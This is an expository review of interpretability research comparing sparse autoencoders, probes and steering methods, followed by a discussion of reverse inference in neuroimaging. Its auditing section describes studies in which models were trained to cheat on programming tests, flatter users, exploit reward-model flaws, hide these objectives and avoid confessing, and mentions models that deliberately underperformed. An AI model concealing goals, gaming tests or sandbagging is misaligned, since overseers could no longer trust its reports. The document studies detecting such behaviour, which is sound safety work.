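Two features can also point in the same direction without doing the same job. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) distinguishes three quantities for a matched pair: the similarity of their directions (c), the similarity of their activations across inputs (ρ), and the ratio of their overall activation sizes (r). If one feature replaces the other, the squared change in its contribution, as a share of the original contribution, is:

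1 + r² − 2rρc

The change is 0 for identical features, because all three quantities are then 1. If the features have identical directions but are never active on the same inputs, ρ is 0 and the change is 2. Substituting is then worse than deleting the original feature, which would produce a change of only 1.

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, found features of this sort in artificial data whose true features were known. Bal examined learned directions with a similarity of at least 0.9 to a true feature, which would normally count as success. In a poorly trained autoencoder, up to 77 percent of these directions were never active when the true feature was present, compared with 9 percent in a well-trained one.

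### Features of the activations or of the model?

An autoencoder might give the same excellent reconstruction of a model's activations every time without describing the model's computation. Its training objective rewards features that account for patterns in the activations, regardless of how later layers use them. Some of those patterns come from the data. If hot days and long days always coincide in a set of texts, an autoencoder may learn a single feature for summer, even if the model processes temperature and day length separately.

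Other patterns are by-products of how the network calculates. Suppose later layers use only the sum of two units, a + b, and ignore the difference, a − b. If the difference has a variance of 100 and the sum a variance of 1, an autoencoder could explain 99 percent of the variation while missing the only part that later layers use. A person might also find a good name for the feature that tracks the difference. Relatedly, Hu and colleagues describe autoencoder features as underdetermined, meaning that the evidence fits more than one account of the mechanism.

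Defenders of autoencoders can point out that ablating GPT-2's stable features made its text predictions much worse. Those features must therefore contain information that the model uses, which is good evidence against the idea that autoencoders find only irrelevant patterns. But the ablations don't show that autoencoders divide this information into the same parts as the model does. Removing features for "blue square," "blue circle" and "blue triangle" would destroy a model's information about blue things even if the model had no such combined parts.

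A more direct reply is to train the autoencoder on an objective that depends on the computation. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) trains autoencoders to preserve the model's final output when the reconstruction replaces the original activations. In the example of the two units, such an autoencoder would gain nothing by tracking the difference. A transcoder goes further by predicting a layer's output from its input, so its features describe a step of the computation instead of a single set of activations. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) favors transcoders because they produce features that people can understand. But as the randomized networks showed, being understandable doesn't establish that the features are the model's own. Korznikov and colleagues did not test transcoders, but suggest that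 the same random baselines would work for them.

Researchers can also make existing designs more reliable. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from many runs, kept those most likely to reappear, and used them as the starting point for a new autoencoder. After a little more training, the new autoencoder had far fewer unstable features than a normal one and explained nearly as much of the variation.

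The most ambitious use of features is building circuits, which connect features in one part of a model to the features they affect in another. Hu and colleagues cite work by Samuel Marks and others, who traced such circuits in language models. In one case, Marks's team removed features that people judged irrelevant to a classifier's task so that the classifier would stop relying on them. Unlike a list of features, a circuit lets researchers predict what will happen when they change one of its parts.

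A circuit can also show that its features are badly chosen. If a later step in a model responds to anything blue, a circuit made from separate color and shape features needs one connection to explain it, while a circuit made from color-shape combinations needs three. Researchers could build circuits from several autoencoders, including some with partly random weights, and compare how simple the circuits are and how well they predict the effects of new interventions. If circuits from fully trained features did clearly better, that would be much stronger evidence that the model uses those features.

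## Which approach does better when the concept is known, and which when it is not?

Researchers can compare probes and sparse autoencoders on a task with a checkable result, such as recognizing harmful requests, without settling whether autoencoder features are real parts of a model. Simpler supervised methods usually do better when someone can name the concept and label examples of it. Autoencoders have produced some striking finds when nobody knew what to look for, but researchers have run far fewer fair comparisons in that setting, and autoencoders helped little in a large one from 2026.

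### Detecting a named concept

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether an athlete plays basketball or whether a headline ran on the front page. They trained probes on activations from Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, using logistic regression and four other standard methods. For the autoencoder probes, they took the 16 or 128 features whose averages differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on those. They scored each probe by the chance that it would rank a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

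They expected autoencoders to help most when training data was poor. A probe on thousands of units can easily fit chance patterns in a small training set, but a probe limited to a few features, each representing one concept, should avoid many of those patterns.

To test whether autoencoder probes would help in practice, they compared a toolkit of the five standard methods with one that also included them. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and scored it on separate test data. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the larger toolkit's average score was slightly lower. The larger toolkit also gave no meaningful average improvement when examples were scarce or one class was rare. When they deliberately mislabeled some training examples, logistic regression on the original activations still did better on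 average than autoencoder probes.

Autoencoder probes often did worse when the test data differed from the training data. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with a score of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French, because it did not activate on the French phrase at all. Its description mentioned living rooms, but it evidently detected something narrower.

An earlier study by Anthropic found a slight advantage for autoencoder probes on a single dataset, using each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text instead of its activation on the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues used the same method, the share of tasks on which autoencoder probes did better rose from 2.2 to 19.6 percent. But when they also gave the ordinary probes a good way to combine tokens, the share fell to 8.7 percent, so much of the apparent advantage came from a weak baseline.

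At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues chose a more practically important task, detecting whether a user intends harm. Their final test used jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's refusals) that the probes had not seen in training. It also included harmless requests about harmful text, such as to repeat it in capital letters. An ordinary linear probe scored 0.999. No single autoencoder feature could fit even the training examples. Probes with about 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse on the new kinds of prompt. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

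Part of the problem was that the autoencoder's reconstructions lost information a probe needs to generalize. A probe trained on them scored only 0.002 lower than one trained on the original activations when the test prompts resembled the training prompts, but 0.048 lower on the new kinds of prompts. Smith and colleagues also consider that the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case even a perfect autoencoder might not isolate one.

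The team lowered the priority of autoencoder research, citing its own result and similar ones from other groups. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), the team's leader describes a broader shift from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to using methods that researchers can test on concrete tasks.

### Steering toward a named concept

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared methods for both detection and steering on 500 concepts, using two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models. The supervised methods learned each concept from 144 texts, half of them with the concept and half without. To score steering, a language model rated each response from 0 to 2 for how well it included the concept (C), how well it followed the user's instruction (I), and how fluent it was (F). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

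score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give 1.5, but a zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero. A method therefore can't do well by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" regardless of the question. These are the averages over both models and all four layers:

| Method | Detection (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
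| Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, which learns one direction for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen with labeled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

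Using labeled texts to choose the features closed most of the gap in detection, so many of the autoencoder's failures came from descriptions that did not fit their features. Wu, Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic descriptions tend to focus on particular words and miss more abstract ideas. The score for counting words, a method that doesn't use the model's activations, suggests that the detection task was also fairly easy.

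The linear probe was nearly the best at detecting concepts but steered the model worse than the autoencoder did. One likely reason is that a probe may put weight on some units only to cancel out something unrelated, such as text length in the earlier example. Steering with the probe's direction changes those units too. The difference between averages doesn't have this problem, and it steered more than twice as well as the probe. Asking the model to mention the concept worked far better still, which is unsurprising because developers train these models to follow instructions.

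Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench understated what autoencoders can do. They matched features to user tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball," and kept the features that also affected the model's output. They then chose a separate steering strength for each feature. Their features came close to the LoRA scores reported in AxBench, but not to prompting.

This shows that a good feature can steer well, but it is only a partial rebuttal. The method needs labeled posts, so a person has again supplied the concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen also kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags from each set, which makes their method look better because it is tested on concepts it represents well. AxBench tested every method on whatever concepts were in its list.

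In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked whether autoencoders with easily described features are also better for steering. They trained 90 autoencoders, covering three models, five designs and six levels of sparsity, and ranked them on both qualities. The more interpretable autoencoder in a pair was also the better one for steering about 65 percent of the time. Kendall's coefficient, the share of pairs on which the two rankings agree minus the share on which they disagree, was 0.298.

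Wang and colleagues then selected features by how much amplifying each one changed the model's confidence in its most likely next token. On Gemma 2 2B this raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328, and the other two models also improved greatly. They tried several groups of features and kept the best one for each autoencoder, which may exaggerate the gain. With the selected features, the coefficient fell to 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero. The study ranked whole autoencoders, so it doesn't show whether clearer features within one autoencoder steer better than obscure ones. But it shows that a high description score is a poor reason to choose an autoencoder for steering.

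Supervised methods can also be used to evaluate unsupervised ones. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) uses a task whose mechanism was already partly understood, in which a model must work out who receives something in a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The researchers computed a dictionary of features from known properties of the sentences, such as the names and their order, and used it to evaluate autoencoders. In autoencoders trained on the task, they found occlusion, in which one concept hides another, and oversplitting, in which a single concept is spread over many features. Researchers can build such a dictionary only when they already know which properties matter.

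### Finding a concept nobody has named

Peng and colleagues accept the negative results but argue that the tests used the wrong kind of task. Detection and steering both start from a concept a person has supplied, and many methods work well when the concept is known. Few methods can list thousands of candidate concepts from which a researcher can pick the ones that answer a question.

In their main example, Rajiv Movva, one of the group, and others studied what makes people click on news headlines. They trained an autoencoder on numerical representations of the headlines, selected the features that best predicted engagement, and had a language model name them. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the alternatives they tested, which included asking a language model directly, grouping words into topics, and counting phrases. Human raters also found its hypotheses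 more helpful. In a second study, Movva and others used a similar approach on data about which chatbot responses people prefer. They found that raters often favored toxic responses and tended to reject ones that emphasized environmental sustainability.

Peng and colleagues also cite work by Jack Lindsey and others at Anthropic, which found steps in how a language model produces its answers that few people would have thought to train a probe for. In one example, the model had just written a line of verse ending in "grab it." Before it began the next line, features for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were already active, and the next line ended in "rabbit." Experiments that changed these features confirmed that the model was planning ahead. When the model added 36 and 59, one feature represented a final digit of 5 and another represented a sum of roughly 40 and 50, which together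 gave 95.

An unreliable feature can still help researchers discover a concept. Suppose a feature detects only 60 percent of the headlines about protests. Once a researcher gets the idea from it that protests matter, they can have every headline labeled for protests and test the idea without using the feature again.

An autoencoder feature for question marks also led Smith and colleagues to notice that the harmful prompts in their data were all instructions, never questions. They fixed the problem before comparing methods, so the ordinary probe's excellent score depended partly on what the autoencoder had revealed. But ordinary probes can lead to such discoveries too. Kantamneni and colleagues used an autoencoder to find that the AI texts in a dataset of human and AI writing ended in a period more often than the human texts. They could also find this by running an ordinary probe over 2.8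 million tokens and seeing that it responded most strongly to punctuation.

A standard collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences contained many wrong labels. When three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, the result differed from the label for a quarter of them. An autoencoder feature and an ordinary probe could both be used to find mislabeled sentences. The two had about the same accuracy overall, but the feature did considerably better on the mislabeled sentences.

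Supervised methods can also supply long lists of concepts. Wu, Arora and colleagues built labeled data for 16,000 concepts at less than $0.00006 per example. At 144 examples per concept, the total comes to less than $140. A researcher could search the directions learned from this data for ones that predict clicks, just as with autoencoder features. Here the concept names came from an autoencoder, but a language model could also write such a list, and discovery studies should include one as a baseline.

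Peng and colleagues concede that autoencoders are improving at tasks with known concepts, and that some researchers think those tasks matter most. The distinction between known and unknown concepts is still useful, but their evidence for it compares different kinds of study. The negative results come from benchmarks that compare methods across many tasks. Among the main positive examples, the headline study also compared methods, but the work on rhyme and arithmetic showed that a method could find something without showing that it would find more than another method.

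### Looking for a hidden objective

An audit tests discovery more directly because someone has planted the answer. In 2025, Samuel Marks and others trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its responses, and to conceal that objective. Four teams looked for the objective without being told what it was, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

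This was encouraging, but the number of successful teams is little evidence of how much autoencoders helped. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes such audits as drawing on behavioral tests, data analysis and autoencoder tools. If a team notices a suspicious feature and then finds the explanation in the training data, the feature may have been essential, or it may only have saved some time. To measure the autoencoder's contribution, researchers need to repeat the audit with and without it, using people who don't already know the answer.

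Sheshadri and colleagues solved this problem by using an AI agent as the investigator, since an agent can start every run afresh. They gave each copy of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users, favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or cheating on programming tests. They used two methods to instill each behavior and two to train the model not to confess, which produced 56 models. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model but had no access to the training data. In most versions of the experiment, it also had one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right. The researchers ran every combination of model and tool 16 times.

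With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tools used only the model's inputs and outputs. One, in which a second AI model wrote many texts for the target to continue outside the usual chat format, raised the success rate to 58.0 percent. Similar tools that made the target write the user's side of a conversation, or begin its answer with particular words, reached 53.2 and 51.6 percent. Autoencoders provided little benefit on any type of model. Steering the model toward honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3 percent, partly because it led models to report faults they did not have.

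The autoencoder did help with one of the models that were skeptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The agent found this behavior in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance and criticism of government. However, the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 runs with each of three other tools. Sheshadri and colleagues also chose this case to illustrate what a tool can do, so the size of the improvement is not typical.

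In another model, the autoencoder found relevant evidence that the agent failed to use. The hidden behavior was to write programs that gave the expected answers to tests without solving the problem. The autoencoder found features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code and never guessed the behavior. Checking a hypothesis against evidence is much easier than thinking of the right one. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, is well behind the best agents of late 2026, so a more capable one might do better.

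The autoencoder tool's design may also have limited its performance. The tool showed the agent the features that were most active on 50 general-purpose prompts. If a behavior appears only when the model writes reward functions, the features related to it may not be active on such prompts, just as a decomposition of brain responses can't find a food component if the images shown include no food.

The best tools also had limits. Text continuation averaged 58.0 percent largely because its rate was above 80 percent on models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it. Continuing raw text probably led these models to repeat what was in the documents. On the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

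Other recent work gives more support to looking inside models, though not necessarily with autoencoders. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an audit in which inputs and outputs alone were not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. They also cite a 2025 study by Julian Minder and others, who had an AI agent compare a model's activations before and after additional training. The agent identified the subject of that training much more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. This simple contrast between two models is a form of discovery because nobody has to name the subject in advance.

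Activation oracles, another new tool, are language models trained to answer questions about activations. They were among the best internal tools in AuditBench, beating chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviors in the easiest type of model. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* still uses sparse features but compares them across a panel of reference models. Auditors link a difference in the models' outputs to particular features, then intervene on those features to test the link.

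### What would a fair test of discovery require?

A benchmark with known concepts counts every failure. If an autoencoder has no good feature for one of the 500 concepts in AxBench, its average goes down. Researchers usually publish a search for unknown concepts only when it finds something. Suppose 20 groups each search a model with the same tool, and four find something interesting. If only those four publish, readers see four successes out of four, although the true rate is 20 percent. In a fair test, researchers would register every search before it begins and report the result even if they find nothing.

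It would also include models with nothing hidden in them. Every model in AuditBench had a planted behavior, so the results can't show how often a tool would lead an investigator to report a hidden behavior in a normal model. Allowing more guesses also makes success by chance more likely. If an investigator could list 40 plausible bad behaviors and the hidden one was always among them, ten random guesses would succeed 25 percent of the time. Investigators using chat alone succeeded 35.5 percent of the time in AuditBench, so it would help to compare them with an investigator that never sees the model.

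Each method should have the same investigator, time and computing budget, and its developers should put as much effort into the alternatives as into their own tool. For an autoencoder, the alternatives include a probe run over a large body of text, a language model's list of suggestions, and a simple comparison of activations. If auditors would normally have the training data, some investigators should have only the training data. The test should also measure combinations of methods, since an autoencoder that adds nothing to chatting with the model might still help someone reading the data.

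Sheshadri and colleagues note that planting a behavior through narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model, so behaviors that develop during ordinary training may be harder to find. Nobody has an answer key for those behaviors, but researchers can still score a discovery by what it predicts. Each investigator would predict how the model will behave on new kinds of input, and a separate group would run those inputs without knowing which method produced which prediction. Investigators would get credit for correct predictions that people who had only chatted with the model did not make.

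## When does an active brain region or model feature show that a process is under way?

An auditor who sees a feature labeled "deception" become active may conclude that the model is deceiving someone. Brain researchers call this kind of reasoning reverse inference. They use it when they see activity in a region that other studies have linked to pain and conclude that the person in the scanner is in pain. Forward inference, the usual kind, starts from the process, as when researchers cause pain and see which regions respond. Both hypothesis-led and discovery-led work can lead to reverse inference, because once a region or feature has a name, people tend to take every new activation as a sign of the process it is named after.

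### Why the argument is invalid

The neuroscientist Russell Poldrack, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), complained of an "epidemic" of arguments like this one:

1. In this study, area Z was active during task A.
2. In other studies, area Z was active when people used mental process X.
3. Therefore, people doing task A were using process X.

Activity in area Z does not prove that process X is under way, even if process X always activates it, just as clouds do not prove that it is raining, even if there are always clouds when it rains. Inferring the process from the activity is an error that logicians call affirming the consequent. The inference would be valid only if area Z were never active without process X.

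Some studies have relied on this argument for their main conclusion. In one of Poldrack's examples, punishing players who had cheated in an economic game activated people's dorsal striatum. Other studies had linked this brain area to reward, so the researchers inferred that punishing cheaters was rewarding. In another example, the striatum of mother rats was more active when they suckled their pups than when they received cocaine, so the researchers concluded that suckling was more rewarding.

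An invalid argument can still provide evidence for its conclusion. Suppose it rains on 20 percent of days, 30 percent are cloudy, and it never rains without clouds. The chance of rain on a cloudy day is then 0.2 / 0.3, or 67 percent. Clouds more than triple the probability of rain, though they don't prove that it is raining.

### How much does activity in Broca's area tell us?

Bayes' theorem gives the corresponding calculation for a brain region:

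P(process | activity) = P(activity | process) × P(process) / P(activity)

P(process | activity) is the probability that the process is under way, given that the region is active. P(process) is the prior probability, before anyone looks at the scan. P(activity) is how often the region is active, with or without the process.

Poldrack applied this to Broca's area, a region in the left frontal lobe that researchers often associate with language. He used BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers, and counted how many comparisons reported activity within a 20-millimeter-wide cube in that region.

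| | Language studies | Other studies |
|---|---|---|
| Area active | 166 | 199 |
| Area not active | 703 | 2,154 |

The area was active in 166 of 869 language comparisons (19.1 percent) and in 199 of the 2,353 other comparisons (8.5 percent). The ratio of these rates, called the Bayes factor, is about 2.3. It measures how selective the area is for language, based on how often the area responds rather than how strongly.

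To use a Bayes factor, a researcher converts the prior probability into odds and multiplies them by the factor. If the researcher judges before the scan that language processing is as likely as not, the prior odds are 1 to 1. Activity with a Bayes factor of 2.3 raises the odds to 2.3 to 1, a probability of 0.69. By a common convention, a Bayes factor below 3 is weak evidence and one above 10 is strong.

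The answer depends heavily on the prior, or base rate. Poldrack argues that the prior will often be low, because researchers typically use reverse inference to explain activity they did not expect, in tasks that were not designed to involve the process. If the prior for language processing is 10 percent, activity in Broca's area raises the probability only to about 20 percent. In the database itself, 166 of the 365 comparisons in which the area was active were about language, or 45 percent, so even in Broca's area, activity was more likely to come from a study of something else.

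Smaller regions gave stronger evidence. A cube 4 millimeters wide gave a Bayes factor of 4.5, enough to raise a prior of 50 percent to 82 percent, while a 40-millimeter cube gave only 1.7. Broca's area in a standard atlas has about the volume of a 28-millimeter cube, so many everyday inferences probably rely on regions too large to be selective. But Poldrack centered the cubes on a point that an earlier study had linked to language, and shrinking a cube around another point might not help as much. A very small cube at a fixed position may also contain different functional areas in different people, which is the problem localizers were designed to solve.

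The counts are also limited because BrainMap records what researchers set out to study, in broad categories such as "language" and "attention," while a reverse inference is about what was happening in someone's mind. A person in a memory experiment may also be using language, for example by silently naming the pictures. Poldrack concluded that strong reverse inferences would require a much more detailed list of mental processes.

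Researchers can also use other evidence to raise the prior probability that a process is under way. Joshua Greene and others scanned people as they considered moral dilemmas and inferred from the active regions that some dilemmas engaged emotion more than others. They also measured response times. When a dilemma involved personally harming someone, such as pushing a person off a bridge to save several others, people took longer to call the act appropriate than to call it inappropriate. For impersonal dilemmas, the opposite was true. If the delay reflects emotional conflict, it supports the conclusion that personal dilemmas engage emotion more, without any assumption about what the brain regions do.

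### Voters, phones and the insula

In November 2007, *The New York Times* published "This Is Your Brain on Politics," an opinion article that used brain scans to describe what voters felt about presidential candidates. Poldrack's lecture slides, *Inferring mental states from neuroimaging data*, reproduce several of its claims. The article said that activity in men's medial orbital prefrontal cortex showed an "emotional connection" to Democratic candidates. It reported that pictures of Fred Thompson activated the inferior frontal cortex, which it associated with empathy. It also concluded from increased insula activity that people who disliked John Edwards felt disgust when they saw him.

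Three days later, the newspaper printed a reply from 17 neuroscientists, including Poldrack. They wrote that a brain region usually takes part in many mental states, so activity in one region isn't enough to tell that a person is anxious. For example, the article had treated amygdala activity as a sign of anxiety, but the amygdala also responds to arousal and positive emotions. The claim about Thompson has the same weakness. The inferior frontal cortex includes Broca's area, which is involved in language, so another writer could have concluded that his picture made people think of words.

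In 2011, the same newspaper published an article by Martin Lindstrom about 16 young people whose insula was active when they saw and heard a ringing iPhone. Lindstrom took this activity as a sign of love and compassion, rather than disgust as in the earlier case, and concluded that they loved their phones. Poldrack and 44 other neuroscientists replied that the insula is active in as many as a third of all brain imaging studies, and that in studies of decision-making it is more often associated with negative emotions.

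That figure limits what activity in the insula can show. P(activity | process) can't exceed 1, so P(process | activity) can't exceed P(process) / P(activity). If the insula is active a third of the time, activity there can at most triple the probability of any process. Someone who thought there was a 2 percent chance that these people felt love for their phones should have raised that estimate to 6 percent at most, even if love always activates the insula.

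### Neurosynth and pattern decoding

Counting studies by hand for every region would take too long. In 2011, Tal Yarkoni, Poldrack and others introduced Neurosynth, a program that collects the data automatically. It extracts the coordinates of brain activity from published papers, along with the words that appear often in each paper, and treats a word such as "pain" as a sign that the paper studied pain. According to Poldrack's slides, it found 84 percent of the coordinates in a database compiled by hand.

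For every voxel and word, Neurosynth estimates how often papers that use the word report activity there and how often other papers do. These are the same two rates Poldrack calculated for Broca's area. Calzavarini and Cevolani, in *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*, write that Neurosynth covers more than 14,000 studies. That is a large sample but a minority of the literature. *Neurosynth Compose* (2026), a paper about a newer platform for combining studies, puts the total at over 60,000.

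In pattern decoding, researchers train a classifier on activity across many voxels to tell which of several processes was under way, then test it on new scans. *Comprehensive decoding mental processes from Web repositories of functional brain images* (2022) explains that a standard contrast shows that a process activates an area but gives no evidence that the activity is specific to that process, whereas a decoder must distinguish the process from others.

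A decoder can only distinguish the processes it was trained on. A classifier trained on scans of people with and without pain labels every new scan "pain" or "no pain," even if the person is frightened or doing arithmetic. If fear produces a pattern more like the pain scans than the others, the classifier will label it "pain." Neurosynth includes many more alternatives, but its evidence comes from the wording of papers and from coordinates averaged over groups of people.

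### Does the anterior cingulate signal pain?

Studies of pain, attention, mental conflict and many other things report activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a strip of tissue near the midline of the brain. In *The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain* (2015), Lieberman and Eisenberger used Neurosynth to argue that pain explains this activity better than the alternatives do.

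They chose eight points along the region and compared "pain" with "executive," "conflict" and "salience," three words that stand for rival theories. At each point, they calculated a z-score, which measures how strong the evidence is that activity and a word are associated at all. Pain passed their threshold at seven of the eight points, conflict at one, and the other two at none. Among all the psychological terms in the database, pain ranked first at six points. They concluded that, of these processes, researchers could reliably infer only pain from activity in the region.

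Yarkoni, Neurosynth's creator, disagreed in two blog posts. In *No, the dorsal anterior cingulate is not selective for pain* (2015), he objected that a z-score measures the strength of the evidence for an association, not the strength of the association. A weak association can have a high z-score if enough papers have studied it. When he ranked words by probability instead, "pain" was often not at the top. At one location in the brain, "experiencing" scored 86 percent, "pain" 82 percent and "empathic" 81 percent. At another, the leading words were "aversive," "anxiety disorders" and "conditioned."

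Lieberman and Eisenberger had avoided these probabilities because small samples can inflate them, which is a reasonable concern about rare words such as "empathic." The number of papers also can't fully explain their result, because the database had more studies for "executive" (531) than for "pain" (410), yet "executive" did not pass the threshold anywhere. Yarkoni accepts that pain has a relatively strong association with part of the region, but he denies that this makes the region selective for pain or allows anyone to infer pain from activity there.

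The second denial rests on base rates. *Still not selective* (Yarkoni, 2015) explains that the probabilities on Neurosynth's website assume every word has an even chance of applying before anyone looks at the brain. Yarkoni's team chose this prior so that users could compare common and rare words. But "pain" appears in only about 3.5 percent of the studies. A probability of 82 percent with an even prior implies a Bayes factor of 0.82 / 0.18, or about 4.6. The table applies that factor to three priors. The second prior comes from Yarkoni's suggestion that pain might be ten times as common in life as in imaging studies.

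| Prior probability of pain | Probability of pain after seeing activity |
|---|---|
| 3.5% | 14% |
| 35% | 71% |
| 50% | 82% |

"Motor" appears in about 18 percent of studies. Even if activity at this point gave no information about movement, a study that reported it would be more likely to involve movement (18 percent) than pain (14 percent). The z-score for pain is the same whichever prior a researcher uses, so it can't show whether pain is likely. Lieberman and Eisenberger had warned that a figure of 82 percent does not mean an 82 percent chance of pain, but they still said researchers could reliably infer pain.

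Wager, Atlas, Yarkoni, Poldrack and six others then replied with a letter, *Pain in the ACC?* (2016), in the journal that had published the original paper. They had checked Neurosynth by hand. They took one of the points that had seemed highly selective for pain, found 647 studies that reported activity within 8 millimeters of it, and classified the first 240 by topic. Only 12 percent were about pain, while half were about cognition. They also pointed out that only a small minority of the neurons in the region respond to pain.

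Part of the dispute was about the word "selective." In their reply to Yarkoni, Lieberman and Eisenberger distinguished a strong sense, in which only pain activates the region, from a weak one, in which pain activates it more reliably than the other processes they compared. They said they meant the weak sense. Mouraux and Iannetti (2018), in *The search for pain biomarkers in the human brain*, would call the strong sense "specific" and treat selectivity as a matter of degree. They think specificity is practically impossible to prove, because researchers would have to test every condition that might produce the response.

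Their review also presents evidence that doesn't depend on counting words. Striking but painless sounds, touches and flashes can produce much the same brain response as pain. Even people born unable to feel pain show a virtually identical response to stimuli that would hurt others. Iannetti was not a neutral reviewer, since he had signed the letter against Lieberman and Eisenberger, but this result is hard to reconcile with treating the response as a sign of pain.

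Mouraux and Iannetti say that a fair test of whether a brain region responds specifically to pain needs painless stimuli that are as unpleasant, attention-grabbing and important to the person as the painful ones. Otherwise, a region that responds to anything alarming will seem specific to pain. This matters most for patients who can't describe what they feel. One press release announced that newborns feel pain as adults do because their brains respond similarly to painful stimuli. Newborns may well feel pain, but a brain response that also occurs without pain is weak evidence that they do.

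Calzavarini and Cevolani note that Neurosynth has renamed its "reverse inference maps" to "association tests." The new name better describes what a z-score shows.

### Two defenses

Florian Hutzler argued in *NeuroImage* that reverse inference can be much more reliable within a single kind of task. Suppose a region is active in 20 percent of all studies that involve reward and 10 percent of those that don't, which gives a Bayes factor of 2. In gambling games alone, the figures might be 60 percent and 6 percent, which gives a factor of 10, because the other things that activate the region seldom happen in those games. A researcher running a new gambling study should use the factor of 10.

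Poldrack (2013) accepted this analysis in *Is reverse inference a fallacy?* but thought it applied to few real cases. He argued that researchers usually turn to reverse inference when they don't know what to expect from a task and lack earlier data from similar tasks. He wrote that Hutzler's paper "basically makes my point for me." He also objected to the phrase "reverse inference fallacy," which had become common in peer reviews, because he had never claimed that reverse inference was worthless.

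The philosopher Edouard Machery proposed asking a narrower question that needs no prior. Instead of asking whether a process is likely, a researcher compares two named processes by how well each predicts the activity:

P(activity | process 1) / P(activity | process 2)

If pain activates a region 40 percent of the time and mental conflict activates it 10 percent of the time, activity favors pain over conflict by a factor of 4. This factor doesn't depend on how common pain is or how many other things activate the region. Comparing two processes this way suits experiments designed to decide between two theories. But if hunger activates the region 80 percent of the time, activity favors hunger over pain by a factor of 2, and a researcher who compared only pain and conflict would miss this.

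This comparison supports part of what Lieberman and Eisenberger found. Activity at most of their eight points probably favors pain over executive control. But concluding that someone with activity there is probably in pain also requires a prior and a full list of alternatives.

Calzavarini and Cevolani distinguish strong reverse inference, which is used to justify a conclusion, from weak reverse inference, which is used to suggest a hypothesis. They argue that philosophers and scientists have almost ignored the weak form. In a 2011 review, Poldrack had similarly called reverse inference a useful way to generate new hypotheses, especially when it draws on real data instead of an informal reading of the literature. A hypothesis with a 14 percent probability of being true can be worth testing, particularly if the test is easy to run. Names for components and features, such as "food-selective,"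 often begin as guesses of this kind.

### What a feature's label leaves out

A feature's label usually comes from the passages on which the feature is most active. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025), a survey of automatic labeling, gives an example in which one snippet is about childhood memories, another expresses a deep appreciation for science, and a third describes a rewarding part of a career. The resulting label is "Personal experiences or opinions." The label "sincere, reflective writing" would fit the snippets equally well, and they don't show what the feature does when it is only moderately active.

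Suppose a feature's 100 strongest examples, out of a million passages, are all legal text. Researchers label it "legal text," and then someone checks every passage:

| | Legal text | Other text |
|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 3,000 | 7,000 |
| Feature not active | 3,000 | 987,000 |

The label is right for all of the strongest examples but for only 30 percent of all activations. The feature is active on 50 percent of legal passages and 0.7 percent of others, which gives a Bayes factor of about 71, roughly 30 times Poldrack's figure for Broca's area. Most of its activations are still on other text because only 0.6 percent of the passages are legal text.

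Researchers have several ways to measure how well labels fit. In the method that started this work, published by Steven Bills and others in 2023, GPT-4 wrote a label for each of 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. A language model then used the label to predict the neuron's activation on each token, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and actual values. Only about 1,000 neurons, or 0.3 percent, scored at least 0.8. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so no short label could describe them well.

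Labels for sparse autoencoder features do better, but the results depend on the test. Labels did well when Korznikov and colleagues used them to predict which passages would activate a feature. In AxBench, however, features chosen by their labels were much worse at detecting the named concept than features chosen using texts labeled for that concept. The AxBench test is closer to what a user of a label wants to know, because it starts from the concept and measures how well the feature detects it.

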